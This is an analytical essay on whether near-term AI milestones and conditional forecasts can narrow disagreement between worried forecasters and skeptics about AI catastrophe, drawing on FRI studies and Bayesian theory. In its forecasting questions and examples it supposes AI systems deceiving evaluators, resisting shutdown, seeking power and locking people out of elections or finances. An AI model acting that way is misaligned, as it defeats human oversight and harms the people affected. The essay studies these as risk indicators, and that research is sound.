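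A no in 2030 should therefore reassure a worried forecaster most if evaluators have tested the newest internal models for these abilities, published their methods and results, and explained why the models failed. METR's early 2026 finding on shutdown comes closer to this than silence would, because METR had access to the companies' best models and reached a negative conclusion. If no one repeats that work on later models, the answer in 2030 could still be no, but Yael and Riley would have much less reason to lower their forecasts.

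## Why the same events can leave the two sides apart

Even if evaluators test AI thoroughly until 2030 and everyone accepts the results, the two sides could still disagree about catastrophe as much as they did in 2023, because they may disagree about what the results mean for 2100. Theorists have studied when such disagreements should fade as evidence builds up and when they can last.

### When shared evidence should bring people together

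The optimistic result comes from the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Two people watch the same endless series of events and update by Bayes' rule. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, both can be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the series will eventually become almost identical.

This condition is stricter than it sounds because it covers infinite sequences of events. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and another is certain that the rate is 60%. Both think any sequence of ten tosses is possible, but each rules out the long-run rate that the other expects, so no number of tosses will make them agree. Even when the condition holds, the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and the seven years from 2023 to 2030 may be far too short.

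The theorem also covers only forecasts of things people will eventually observe. Two people can agree about every future observation and still disagree about a hidden cause, such as whether AI systems tend to develop dangerous goals. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that if people are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the cause, they may still disagree widely about the cause after seeing unlimited evidence.

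For example, suppose evaluators test a new AI system every month, and 60% of the systems try to deceive them. One forecaster thinks a 60% rate is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The other thinks it is equally likely either way, because good evaluators would provoke deception even in a safe world. Both start with a 20% probability of catastrophe. After enough tests, both know the rate almost exactly, and the first forecaster is at 43% while the second is still at 20%. Further tests can't bring them closer, because they would only confirm the same rate.

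### Opposite conclusions from the same growth

The two groups in the 2023 study estimated the probability that world output will, in some year by 2070, be more than 15% above its previous peak. Their estimates didn't overlap. The concerned participants' ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%, and the skeptics' ranged from 0.1% to about 11%, with a median of 2%.

People who expected such growth also tended to expect catastrophe (the correlation across all 22 participants was 0.72). But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose that such growth had happened, only ten raised their forecasts of catastrophe, while eight lowered them and four made no change.

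| If growth exceeds 15% | Would raise forecast | Would lower it | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Skeptics | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, differed most sharply. Their forecasts for today can be calculated from their other three numbers using the averaging rule.

| | Chance of growth | P(U) today | P(U) with growth | P(U) without it |
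|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 30% | 60% | 13.9% |
| Stella | 52% | 10% | 1% | 19.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 20 | 59 | 5.9 |

Growth would nearly triple the gap between them. Without it, they would end up close together, but Stella would be more worried.

Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI that could end the world would have a lot in common. Stella noticed that the question's rules exclude anything produced by AI outside human control. Growth under those rules would mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and Stella found it hard to see how a catastrophe would follow.

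A question that counted all output might therefore divide them less. But the question's exact terms are probably only part of the explanation, because growth on this scale would be evidence both that AI was powerful and that humanity had so far survived it. Xander, another concerned participant, mentioned that survival as a reason to worry less.

The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp explain in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) how two people can move in opposite directions like this without either reasoning badly. If they agree on how likely an event is if a catastrophe is coming, and how likely it is if not, Bayes' rule moves them both the same way. But what the event implies about catastrophe may depend on some other fact, and if they disagree about that fact, they can move apart.

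For example, Ines and Karl both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They disagree about whether explosive growth requires people to control the AI that produces it. Ines is 90% sure that it does, and Karl is 90% sure that it doesn't. Both think this has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is in the first place, and they agree on how likely growth is in each case:

| Chance of explosive growth | If a catastrophe is coming | If it isn't |
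|---|---|---|
| Growth requires control | 10% | 40% |
| Growth doesn't require control | 60% | 20% |

Ines and Karl agree about the chance of catastrophe today, but they will disagree once they learn whether growth has occurred. Ines gives the top row a weight of 90%, so she puts the chance of growth at 15% if a catastrophe is coming and 38% if it isn't. Seeing growth would lower her forecast to 9%. Karl gives the bottom row a weight of 90%, so his figures are 55% and 22%, and seeing growth would raise his forecast to 38%. If growth didn't occur, Ines's forecast would be 26% and Karl's would be 13%.

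The best reply to this objection is that Ines and Karl are watching the wrong milestone, or at least too few, and need one that bears on control. If they first found out whether growth requires control, seeing growth would then move them both to 6% or both to 43%.

### Whose change of mind counts

Participants also disagreed about whose opinions counted as evidence. The study's most divisive question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) will say by 2030 that their risk estimates have halved. If they do, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts. One skeptic, Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently and hadn't been convincing so far. How much their change of mind should count would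 depend on their reasons.

If the researchers did become less worried, the two sides would move much closer together, almost entirely because the concerned participants would change their forecasts. Even so, the question is expected to widen the median pair's disagreement, as the example of Riley and Claire showed.

The growth question has a similar structure, as does a question about a set of AI policies named after Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. These three questions had the worst convergence scores.

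| Event | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptics) | Concerned participants it would reassure | Expected change in the median pair's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | all | +10.3% |
| Muehlhauser policies | 65% | 15% | all | +7.1% |
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 6 of 11 | +5.3% |

In each case, the concerned participants were much more likely than the skeptics to expect an event that many or all of them would find reassuring. That difference is largely why the gap is expected to grow.

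A question about solving the alignment problem depended even more directly on trust. It would resolve "yes" if a panel chosen by the concerned side decided that most people who had thought carefully about some theoretical solution agreed it should work. The median participant on each side gave this a 5% chance. A "yes" would lower the median concerned participant's forecast of AI catastrophe from 25% to 2% but would not change the median skeptic's.

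None of this requires stubbornness. Someone who thinks a group reasons badly today can easily imagine that group changing its mind for bad reasons. The skeptics were slightly more distrustful. The median skeptic would have learned nothing if alignment researchers had changed their minds, while the median concerned participant would have learned a little if superforecasters had changed theirs.

A panel that both sides had chosen in advance might help. Real changes of mind also usually come with published reasons, which a skeptic like Gus could judge directly. The study's question couldn't include those reasons, so its results may understate how much skeptics would respond.

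### One wording, different events

Two people who suppose that the same event has happened may be imagining different versions of it. Rosenberg and colleagues credit this point to Alex Lawsen and give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system defying powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless case that only technically meets the criteria.

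This could hide agreement between the two sides. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% would stay there after the harmless version but rise to 2% after the alarming one. If they think 19 out of 20 yes answers would be harmless, their forecast given a yes will be about 0.2%, and they will seem to have barely changed their mind. A worried person might respond just as strongly to each version but report a much larger change because they think the alarming version is more likely.

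Answers to the question about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, suggest that people can picture the same event differently and that these pictures can be unstable. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median forecast after such disasters was 37%, which made the disasters one of the group's biggest red flags. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, below the group's usual forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

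This gives more reason to distrust the conditional forecasts than the milestones. After a real event, both sides will know which version happened, and people who seemed to disagree about its meaning may update their forecasts in the same way. More precise questions would reduce the problem beforehand, though Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that precision would remove it.

But people can also disagree about what has already happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that people disagree about things anyone can observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy. They also argue that the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is so imprecise that we might not know whether someone had built it, even afterwards. For milestones like that, the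 two sides could still have different events in mind after 2030.

### A disagreement about later centuries

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen.

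Several skeptics attributed this long delay to the remaining 5% of domains. They thought a few tasks that still needed humans could hold up everything else, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to lag behind cognitive ones, and thought people might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave that last outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

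Participants also argued about whether AI would rapidly speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, said that many technologies help produce more of themselves without causing explosive growth, as when trucks deliver truck parts. Kim added that AI companies could already hire many more researchers if they thought the results were worth the cost. Xander replied that AI researchers would be far cheaper than human ones, and that companies could add them much faster than a human population grows. Dean, another skeptic, answered that data centers and chip factories would still take years to build.

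A milestone showing that AI can do more cognitive work by 2030 would mostly be evidence about a forecast the two groups already share. It would be weaker evidence about what happens after AI reaches that level, where their dates are four centuries apart. But Rodriguez and Harris include Karger's caution that the two sides may have had different ideas of how advanced AI would be once it met the 95% definition, so their agreement may be weaker than it looks from the 90% and 88% figures.

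Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of severe outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| At least one severe outcome from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

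(The last row comes from a separate question about whether none of these outcomes would happen. Medians don't have to add up, so the skeptics' figures for the three periods total nearly 40%.)

The near-agreement over 1,000 years is the best evidence that the dispute is about timing, but the 1,000-year question differs from U in both its deadline and the outcomes it counts. By the end of the study, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high over 1,000 years. Most of the narrowing in the ratio therefore comes from including milder outcomes.

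In percentage points, however, including milder outcomes widens the gap for 2100 from about 20 to 27, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it to 10.

In the interview, Rodriguez took the long-run figures to mean that the skeptics weren't confident things would go well and mainly expected trouble to take longer. That seems partly right, but the two groups also feared different things. Adding up each group's median forecasts for the separate outcomes by 2100 gives a rough breakdown, in which extinction makes up about two thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the skeptics'. The skeptics gave a 4% probability to people deliberately using AI in ways that make life miserable for most of humanity, compared with 2% from the concerned group.

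### Different starting points

Teshi, a concerned participant, said that skeptics tended to make their forecasts by listing everything that must happen for humanity to go extinct and multiplying the probabilities. Teshi and many others in the concerned group instead listed what must happen for humanity to survive.

Ordinary-looking probabilities can produce very different risks, depending on whether extinction or survival is assumed to require several things to happen. If extinction takes five steps, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival takes three successes, each with a 93% chance, the risk is about 20%.

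The choice of list also determines how much a milestone changes the forecast. If AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous, the first of the skeptic's five steps, the skeptic's forecast quadruples, but only to 0.4%, because four steps remain. If the first of the worried person's three successes happens instead, that person's forecast falls from 20% to 13.5%. Neither event gives either person much reason to adopt the other's list.

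Three skeptics said they disagreed with the concerned group mainly about the long chain of steps to extinction. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Blake, a skeptic, preferred to compare AI with earlier scares, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000.

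The groups also gave different weight to theory. One question was about a hypothetical language model proven, by both tests and robust theoretical reasoning, never to describe violence. Seeing such a model would have lowered the median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe to 8% and left the median skeptic's unchanged. Several concerned participants said they would lower their forecasts because the theoretical part would show that researchers understood these models much better.

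A forum debate between Eve, a skeptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows how hard it was to settle a theoretical point. Eve argued that engineers give AI limited goals, such as making a certain number of paper clips within a set time and budget, and that an AI with such a goal would have no reason to seize the world's resources. Wesley replied with a mathematical paper whose results on power-seeking also cover agents with limited goals. Eve answered that the paper described easy shortcuts that posed no existential risk, and Dean objected that a general AI would have more complex goals than the paper assumed. They disagreed mainly about how much the mathematics implied for real systems.

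*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that people who disagree often think in different "primitives", or basic concepts. One person might predict how governments will handle many different crises from a single belief about how competent institutions are, while another judges each crisis separately. One government failure could then change many of the first person's forecasts but only one of the second's. The post proposes that people answer each other's sets of forecasting questions, which might reveal such differences better than giving everyone the same set.

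Evidence can still change people's starting points. One concerned participant's forecast fell from 22.9% to 17.5% during the study after they learned that *Homo sapiens* was less to blame than they had thought for the extinction of other human species. That 5.4-point drop is more than four times the narrowing that the median pair could expect from the evaluators' findings. AI milestones may be the wrong place to look for evidence about some of these starting assumptions.

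### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

A more recent exchange also tests whether people can agree about the near future and still disagree about what comes later. In April 2025, two teams published influential and very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects spread over decades.

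That July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none, according to the two teams' joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They still disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

The teams agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website in 2029. Neither team expected "strong AGI" before 2029. By this they meant AI that could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

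The teams share these predictions, so no outcome would clearly favor either one, although a surprise would count more against the more confident team. But they interpret benchmark results differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think a superhuman score on a programming test doesn't mean AI can replace programmers, and they expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that scores exaggerate usefulness but treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

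Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change readers' minds about their thesis. Their reason is that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve quickly. This is consistent, but it means tests of ability can't do much to refute them. Evidence against them would have to come from how fast people adopt AI and what happens when they do. On the other side, AI Futures Project calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the result will be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant.

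The exchange is weaker evidence than the 2023 study in some ways. Its authors were looking for common ground and didn't give conditional forecasts of catastrophe. *AI 2027* is also hard to score because it is a scenario. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. Events could therefore differ from the scenario without giving the team much reason to abandon its broader view.

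Some earlier events might change minds. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says that Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. People could easily disagree about whether a given product met that standard.

The clearest crux for the two teams is strong AGI. In the Asterisk essay, they agree that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, the world won't be normal and Narayanan and Kapoor's framework will have failed or stopped being useful. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. The teams could therefore learn a lot by the mid-2030s about which of them is right, but they probably won't by 2030.

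## Reasons to think indicators matter more than the experiment suggests

The 2023 experiment assessed 37 questions one at a time, using forecasts that 22 people made in ten minutes or an hour. Near-term indicators could matter more than its results suggest if better questions exist, if many answers arrive together, or if people will change their minds more than they expect to. Indicators could also help people decide what to do, even if the two sides never agree on a probability.

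### Better questions from interviews with experts

Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI tried another way of finding questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a diagram of linked forecasts. It starts with today's probability of an outcome, here AI reducing the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. It branches on whether one event happens, branches again on whether a later event happens, and ends each path with a revised probability of the outcome.

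Interviewees first gave their own probability of extinction. They then thought of events that would make them much more worried and that they considered at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030. They chose the best one, then repeated the exercise for two later dates. The 10% minimum should have excluded most red flags, but interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic and unlikely events.

FRI staff turned these ideas into 75 questions, most of them with exact criteria. For example, one interviewee imagined AI effectively blacklisting large numbers of people from some important part of life. One way to meet the finished question's criteria is for AI systems to keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

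Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers chose a short list based partly on these quick forecasts, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a few of these questions. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two public forecasting sites. The table gives average scores, as a percentage of the maximum VOI, for some of the questions about 2030.

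| By 2030, will… | Chance of a yes (superforecasters / experts) | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lock many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs? | 16% / 37% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| revenue from deep learning double every two years? | 33% / 17% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| experts judge that a pathogen able to cause extinction is possible and will be fairly cheap to make? | 39% / 25% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
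| developers or experts conclude, after a costly incident, that a top lab's AI was deceptive? | 32% / 66% | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI buy goods and services on a large scale without human direction? | 35% / 54% | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| an AI pass a long Turing test that two technologists have bet on? (popular question) | 43% / 57% | 0.27% | 0.15% |

On average, the superforecasters found the interview questions about 2030 nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). For questions with deadlines from 2040 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

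The interview questions about 2030 were about nine times as informative as the popular ones, but both had low VOI, averaging 1.2% and about 0.12% of the maximum. The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction was 0.25%. For someone with that forecast, a typical interview question might have a 30% chance of raising it to 0.41% and a 70% chance of lowering it to 0.18%. A typical popular question would raise it to 0.30% or lower it to 0.23%. The absolute VOI of the interview question would be about 0.00009, roughly a fiftieth of what Alice expects from her question about self-copying AI.

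The top question also ranks first because of one superforecaster's answer. This person gave AI lockouts by 2030 only a 0.5% chance, but said that lockouts would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of their total risk therefore came from futures with lockouts, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. Without that answer, the question's average score would be about 0.5%, and the interview questions as a group would be about six times as informative as the popular ones instead of nine times.

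The popular questions' poor results are also unsurprising, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to predict extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the questions, one about AI making films and one about language models playing chess, scored zero. The comparison shows only that looking for informative questions works better than not looking.

There is less evidence that the interviews found better questions than the 2023 experiment did. All eight superforecasters had taken part in that experiment, so the two studies largely cover the same skeptics. The experts' best question about 2030 scored 1.26% on average, while the best one for the experiment's concerned group had a median score of 2.43%. Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, but a few high scores usually pull an average up. The 75 questions may still include better ones. The researchers randomly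 chose one question to add from those that had done badly in the first round. It was about AI buying goods, and the experts ranked it second out of seven.

For the concerned experts, questions with later deadlines were much more informative, with an average score of 5.9% compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030. This difference did not depend on any one question or person. The superforecasters' averages for the two periods were nearly the same, at 1.2% for 2030 and 1.5% for later deadlines. The concerned experts' highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still lack an AGI that does well on tests of both ability and alignment by 2070. So strong indicators probably exist for people who are worried about AI, but many of them won't be settled by 2030.

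### When many indicators arrive together

By 2030, people will know the answers to all the near-term questions in both studies, and to many that nobody thought to ask. Even if each answer changes their forecasts of catastrophe only slightly, the combined change could be large.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and watches ten indicators. Each has a 60% chance of giving an alarming result if a catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, an alarming result multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. A single alarming result would raise the forecast to 27%. Eight alarming results and two reassuring ones would multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and raise the forecast to 74%. Two alarming results and eight reassuring ones would lower it to 2%.

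One of these indicators provides about 2.6% of the maximum VOI, close to what the best near-term question provides for the concerned group. All ten together provide about 23% if they are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether a catastrophe was coming could not use one result to help predict another.

Real indicators are rarely independent. One breakthrough in training methods could raise AI companies' revenue, improve test scores and cause more incidents, all within a year. If every pair of indicators has a correlation of r after accounting for whether the catastrophe happens, n indicators provide about as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones.

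| Correlation between indicators | Ten are worth this many independent ones | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | about 13% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | about 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | about 5% |

Adding more indicators of the same kind soon stops helping. If the correlation between indicators is 0.3, a hundred of them would provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Karger and colleagues therefore recommended choosing clusters of early-warning signs that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other.

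Accumulated evidence can also change two people's minds without bringing them together. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% watches the same ten indicators and interprets them the same way. If eight of the ten are alarming, the skeptic would end at 1.1% and the worried person at 74%, so the gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 73. If eight are reassuring, both would end close to zero, about two points apart. In both cases the worried person's odds would remain about 250 times the skeptic's. The skeptic would reach 50% only after seeing about 17 more alarming results than reassuring ones, which would take about 85 independent indicators on average even if a catastrophe is coming.

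The best evidence on how real forecasters combine indicators comes from a later survey in the Conditional Trees study. Seven of the superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of yes and no answers to four questions. These were the 2030 questions about lockouts and pathogens, plus two about whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people without an effective response, and whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI that had sought power. If all four answers were yes, the group's average forecast of extinction would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. If all four were no, it would fall to about 0.3 times its starting value.

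That tenfold rise is much larger than most single questions would produce, but far smaller than someone would expect from treating the four events as separate pieces of evidence. When the superforecasters considered the events one at a time, the average increases were 13.4-fold for lockouts, 1.9-fold for pathogens, 23.2-fold for deaths and 2.4-fold for power-seeking. Multiplied together, these exceed 1,400, which would take even a forecast of 0.25% well above 100%. The researchers calculated the averages differently in the two surveys, and extreme answers inflate two of the four figures, so overlap between the events explains only part of the discrepancy. Two of the four events have a 2050 deadline, so the tenfold rise is weak evidence of how far the superforecasters could move by 2030.

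### What each side expects the other to learn

If skeptics misjudge how likely each answer is, they also misjudge how much they will learn. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the median skeptic's VOI from the evaluation question is 0.00000076 using the skeptics' own probabilities of a yes. Using the concerned group's probabilities, it is 0.000091, about 120 times as high.

A skeptic with the group's median answers shows where the difference comes from. This person puts the chance of a yes at 1% and would go from 0.1% to 1% after a yes or to 0.09% after a no. They expect no change on average. But someone who puts the chance of a yes at 25%, as the median concerned participant did, should expect this skeptic's forecast to end up at about 0.32% on average, roughly three times where it started. (For this one imaginary skeptic, VOI would be about 24 times as high with the concerned group's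 probability. The published ratio is larger, probably because it compares medians that come from different people.)

By the same reasoning, a skeptic who is 99% sure that evaluators will find nothing should expect Yael, the concerned participant in the median pair, to fall from 22.9% to about 19.5%. Each side can therefore expect the other to move toward its view.

Some individuals' forecasts could move much further. The superforecaster who would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 10% after AI lockouts thought the lockouts had a 0.5% chance of happening, while the experts put the chance at 37% on average. If the experts are right, this superforecaster's forecast should average about 3.7% after the question resolves. A question's average VOI doesn't capture this because it is calculated from each person's own probabilities.

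It matters, then, which side is better at predicting milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions, so their records don't show which side is better. On the evaluation question, METR's 2026 findings suggest that the skeptics' 1% forecast was too low, so skeptics may well learn more from it than they expected.

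Even so, the larger VOI figure is only about 2% of what Alice expects to learn from her question, because a skeptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% still thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. The answer that would surprise the skeptics would also make people like Yael more worried. The 120-fold difference is therefore a good reason to expect skeptics to change their minds more than they expect to, but a much weaker reason to expect agreement.

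### How well people predict their own changes of mind

All these calculations assume that people know how they would react to an event. The three concerned participants who became less worried because of the political and public response to AI seem to be evidence against this assumption, since their group had expected to learn little from policy questions. The group's median score was 0.44% of the maximum for a question about AI regulation and 0.40% for the Muehlhauser policies.

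The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The three participants lowered their forecasts from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. On the VOI scale, these changes are about 27%, 1.2% and 0.5% of the maximum for each person, so only the first is far larger than you would expect from the policy questions. The participant who made it cited a shift in public opinion and a public statement by leading figures in AI, not a particular law. The one who went from 21% to 18% said the main reason was having thought more carefully about regulation, which their original forecast had largely left out, so only some of the movement was a reaction to events.

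The question about two AI-caused disasters, called "escalating warning shots", is a clearer case. Among the concerned participants, such disasters would raise the median forecast in the ten-minute version of the question but lower it in the hour-long version. The skeptics' answers went the other way, with a median forecast after such disasters of 0.32% in the short version and 1.3% in the long one. For the median pair, the question changed from slightly convergent (a POM of 1.0%) to slightly divergent (−0.9%).

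A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) about this result, and why a warning shot should increase the risk at all when it might make leaders and the public take AI more seriously. FRI replied that the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts mostly for that reason. But the experts in the Conditional Trees study, many of whom were the same people, said that AI lockouts by 2030 would nearly double their forecasts on average. FRI suggested that lockouts might not provoke a useful response, or might be especially hard to recover from. It also warned against reading much into answers from so few experts.

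The superforecasters' answers were unstable too. Their one-minute and 20-minute forecasts were about two months apart, and for the 2030 questions the correlation between the two sets of VOI scores was only 0.03. The question about deep learning revenue scored zero for everyone in the first round and ranked second in the next. The person whose forecast produced the high score on lockouts gave that question 1.8% of the maximum in the first round and 25% in the second. Events during those two months may have changed some minds, and a few questions were reworded, but neither seems likely to explain such a low correlation. Scores for the later questions were much more stable, though largely because the same question stood out both times.

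Random errors in people's answers make VOI look too high, so real changes of mind may not be larger than people predict. VOI counts any difference between today's forecast and a conditional forecast as information, in either direction. Suppose an event with a 30% chance is irrelevant to someone whose forecast is 20%. If they carelessly say that it would change their forecast to 25%, or to 15%, the question will score about 0.7% of the maximum. In the 2023 experiment, the concerned group's median score was below that for 30 of the 37 questions.

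The instability is therefore stronger evidence that the rankings are unreliable than that the scores are too low. It also means nobody should be confident about whether a serious AI disaster would raise or lower worried people's forecasts. Large changes remain possible, like that of the participant who went from 60% to 30%, but we can't tell from the studies how common they will be.

Research on the accuracy of conditional forecasts doesn't yet help much. McCaslin and colleagues say that there is little experimental evidence on how to ask for such forecasts, and that their participants often struggled at first to give consistent ones. Checking the forecasts is also difficult. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts for conditions that people can observe from forecasts for counterfactual conditions,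 which they can't. If evaluators report dangerous capabilities, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. The paper also notes that a forecast can affect which condition comes about. For example, an alarming forecast about unregulated AI might persuade governments to regulate it, and then no one could check the forecast.

A more practical test is to compare people's predicted changes of mind with their actual ones. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants for new forecasts of extinction once the outcomes of the 2030 questions are known. This would show whether people had known what would change their minds, though not whether the new forecasts were right. A larger group can take part through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series that asks for forecasts of extinction with and without each of the study's four most informative events.

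### Agreeing on what to do

People with different forecasts can support the same action. One skeptic in the 2023 experiment thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. The median skeptic put the chance of a disaster on roughly that scale at 1%, so by the first skeptic's standard there was already enough agreement to act in 2023, before any milestone.

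The skeptic and the worried person could agree on some safety measures despite their different forecasts. The world has about eight billion people, so the skeptic's 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and the worried person's 20% chance amounts to 1.6 billion. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation by the skeptic's forecast and 160 million by the worried person's. If both weigh costs against expected lives in the same way, they should both support the measure when its cost is worth less than 800,000 lives, and disagree when its cost is worth between 800,000 and 160 million.

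An indicator can widen this area of agreement even if it doesn't bring the forecasts closer. If evaluators report dangerous capabilities and the skeptic goes from 0.1% to 1%, the skeptic will expect the same measure to save eight million lives, and both sides will accept measures ten times as expensive. The worried person may also have become more worried, so the gap in percentage points could have grown. That would be a failure by VOD, but it might not be one for a government looking for a policy both sides could accept.

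The two sides could also agree in advance on what to do if a red flag appears, since the plan would require little of them unless one appears. However, people who agree that a risk is too high may still disagree about which measures would reduce it, and the calculation above assumed that they don't. Only a few of the skeptics are on record as saying that a 1% risk is too high, and the group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was well below 1%.

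Karger and colleagues proposed a way to work on the disagreement about measures. Forecasters would estimate the risk with and without a policy on every branch of a conditional tree, which would show where they disagree about its effects. They would assume the policy takes effect immediately, because otherwise their forecasts would confuse the policy's effects with the circumstances in which governments adopt it. For instance, a carbon tax might work well but look useless if politicians would pass it only after Florida was underwater. The Forecasting Research Institute now lists conditional forecasts about policies as part of its work.

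Indicators could also help governments decide what to monitor. In interviews for the Conditional Trees study, 15 of the 21 experts named signs related to alignment among the best warnings of extinction, and ten named actual harm caused by AI. Popular forecasting questions were more often about AI's abilities and the money going into it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that regulators who mainly track abilities and investment may be giving them too much weight. Their scores only partly support this, because the superforecasters' second most informative question about 2030 was about revenue from deep learning, and the experts' was about large-scale purchasing by AI.

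## What happened to risk forecasts when AI milestones arrived early

In the 2023 experiment, people predicted how events would change their minds. Some of those events have now happened, as have others from the 2022 tournament, and several came years earlier than most forecasters expected. We can therefore check whether the people who anticipated them held a particular view of the long-run danger. It is harder to check whether anyone changed their forecast of catastrophe afterwards.

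### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first whose answers were known. These covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

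Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

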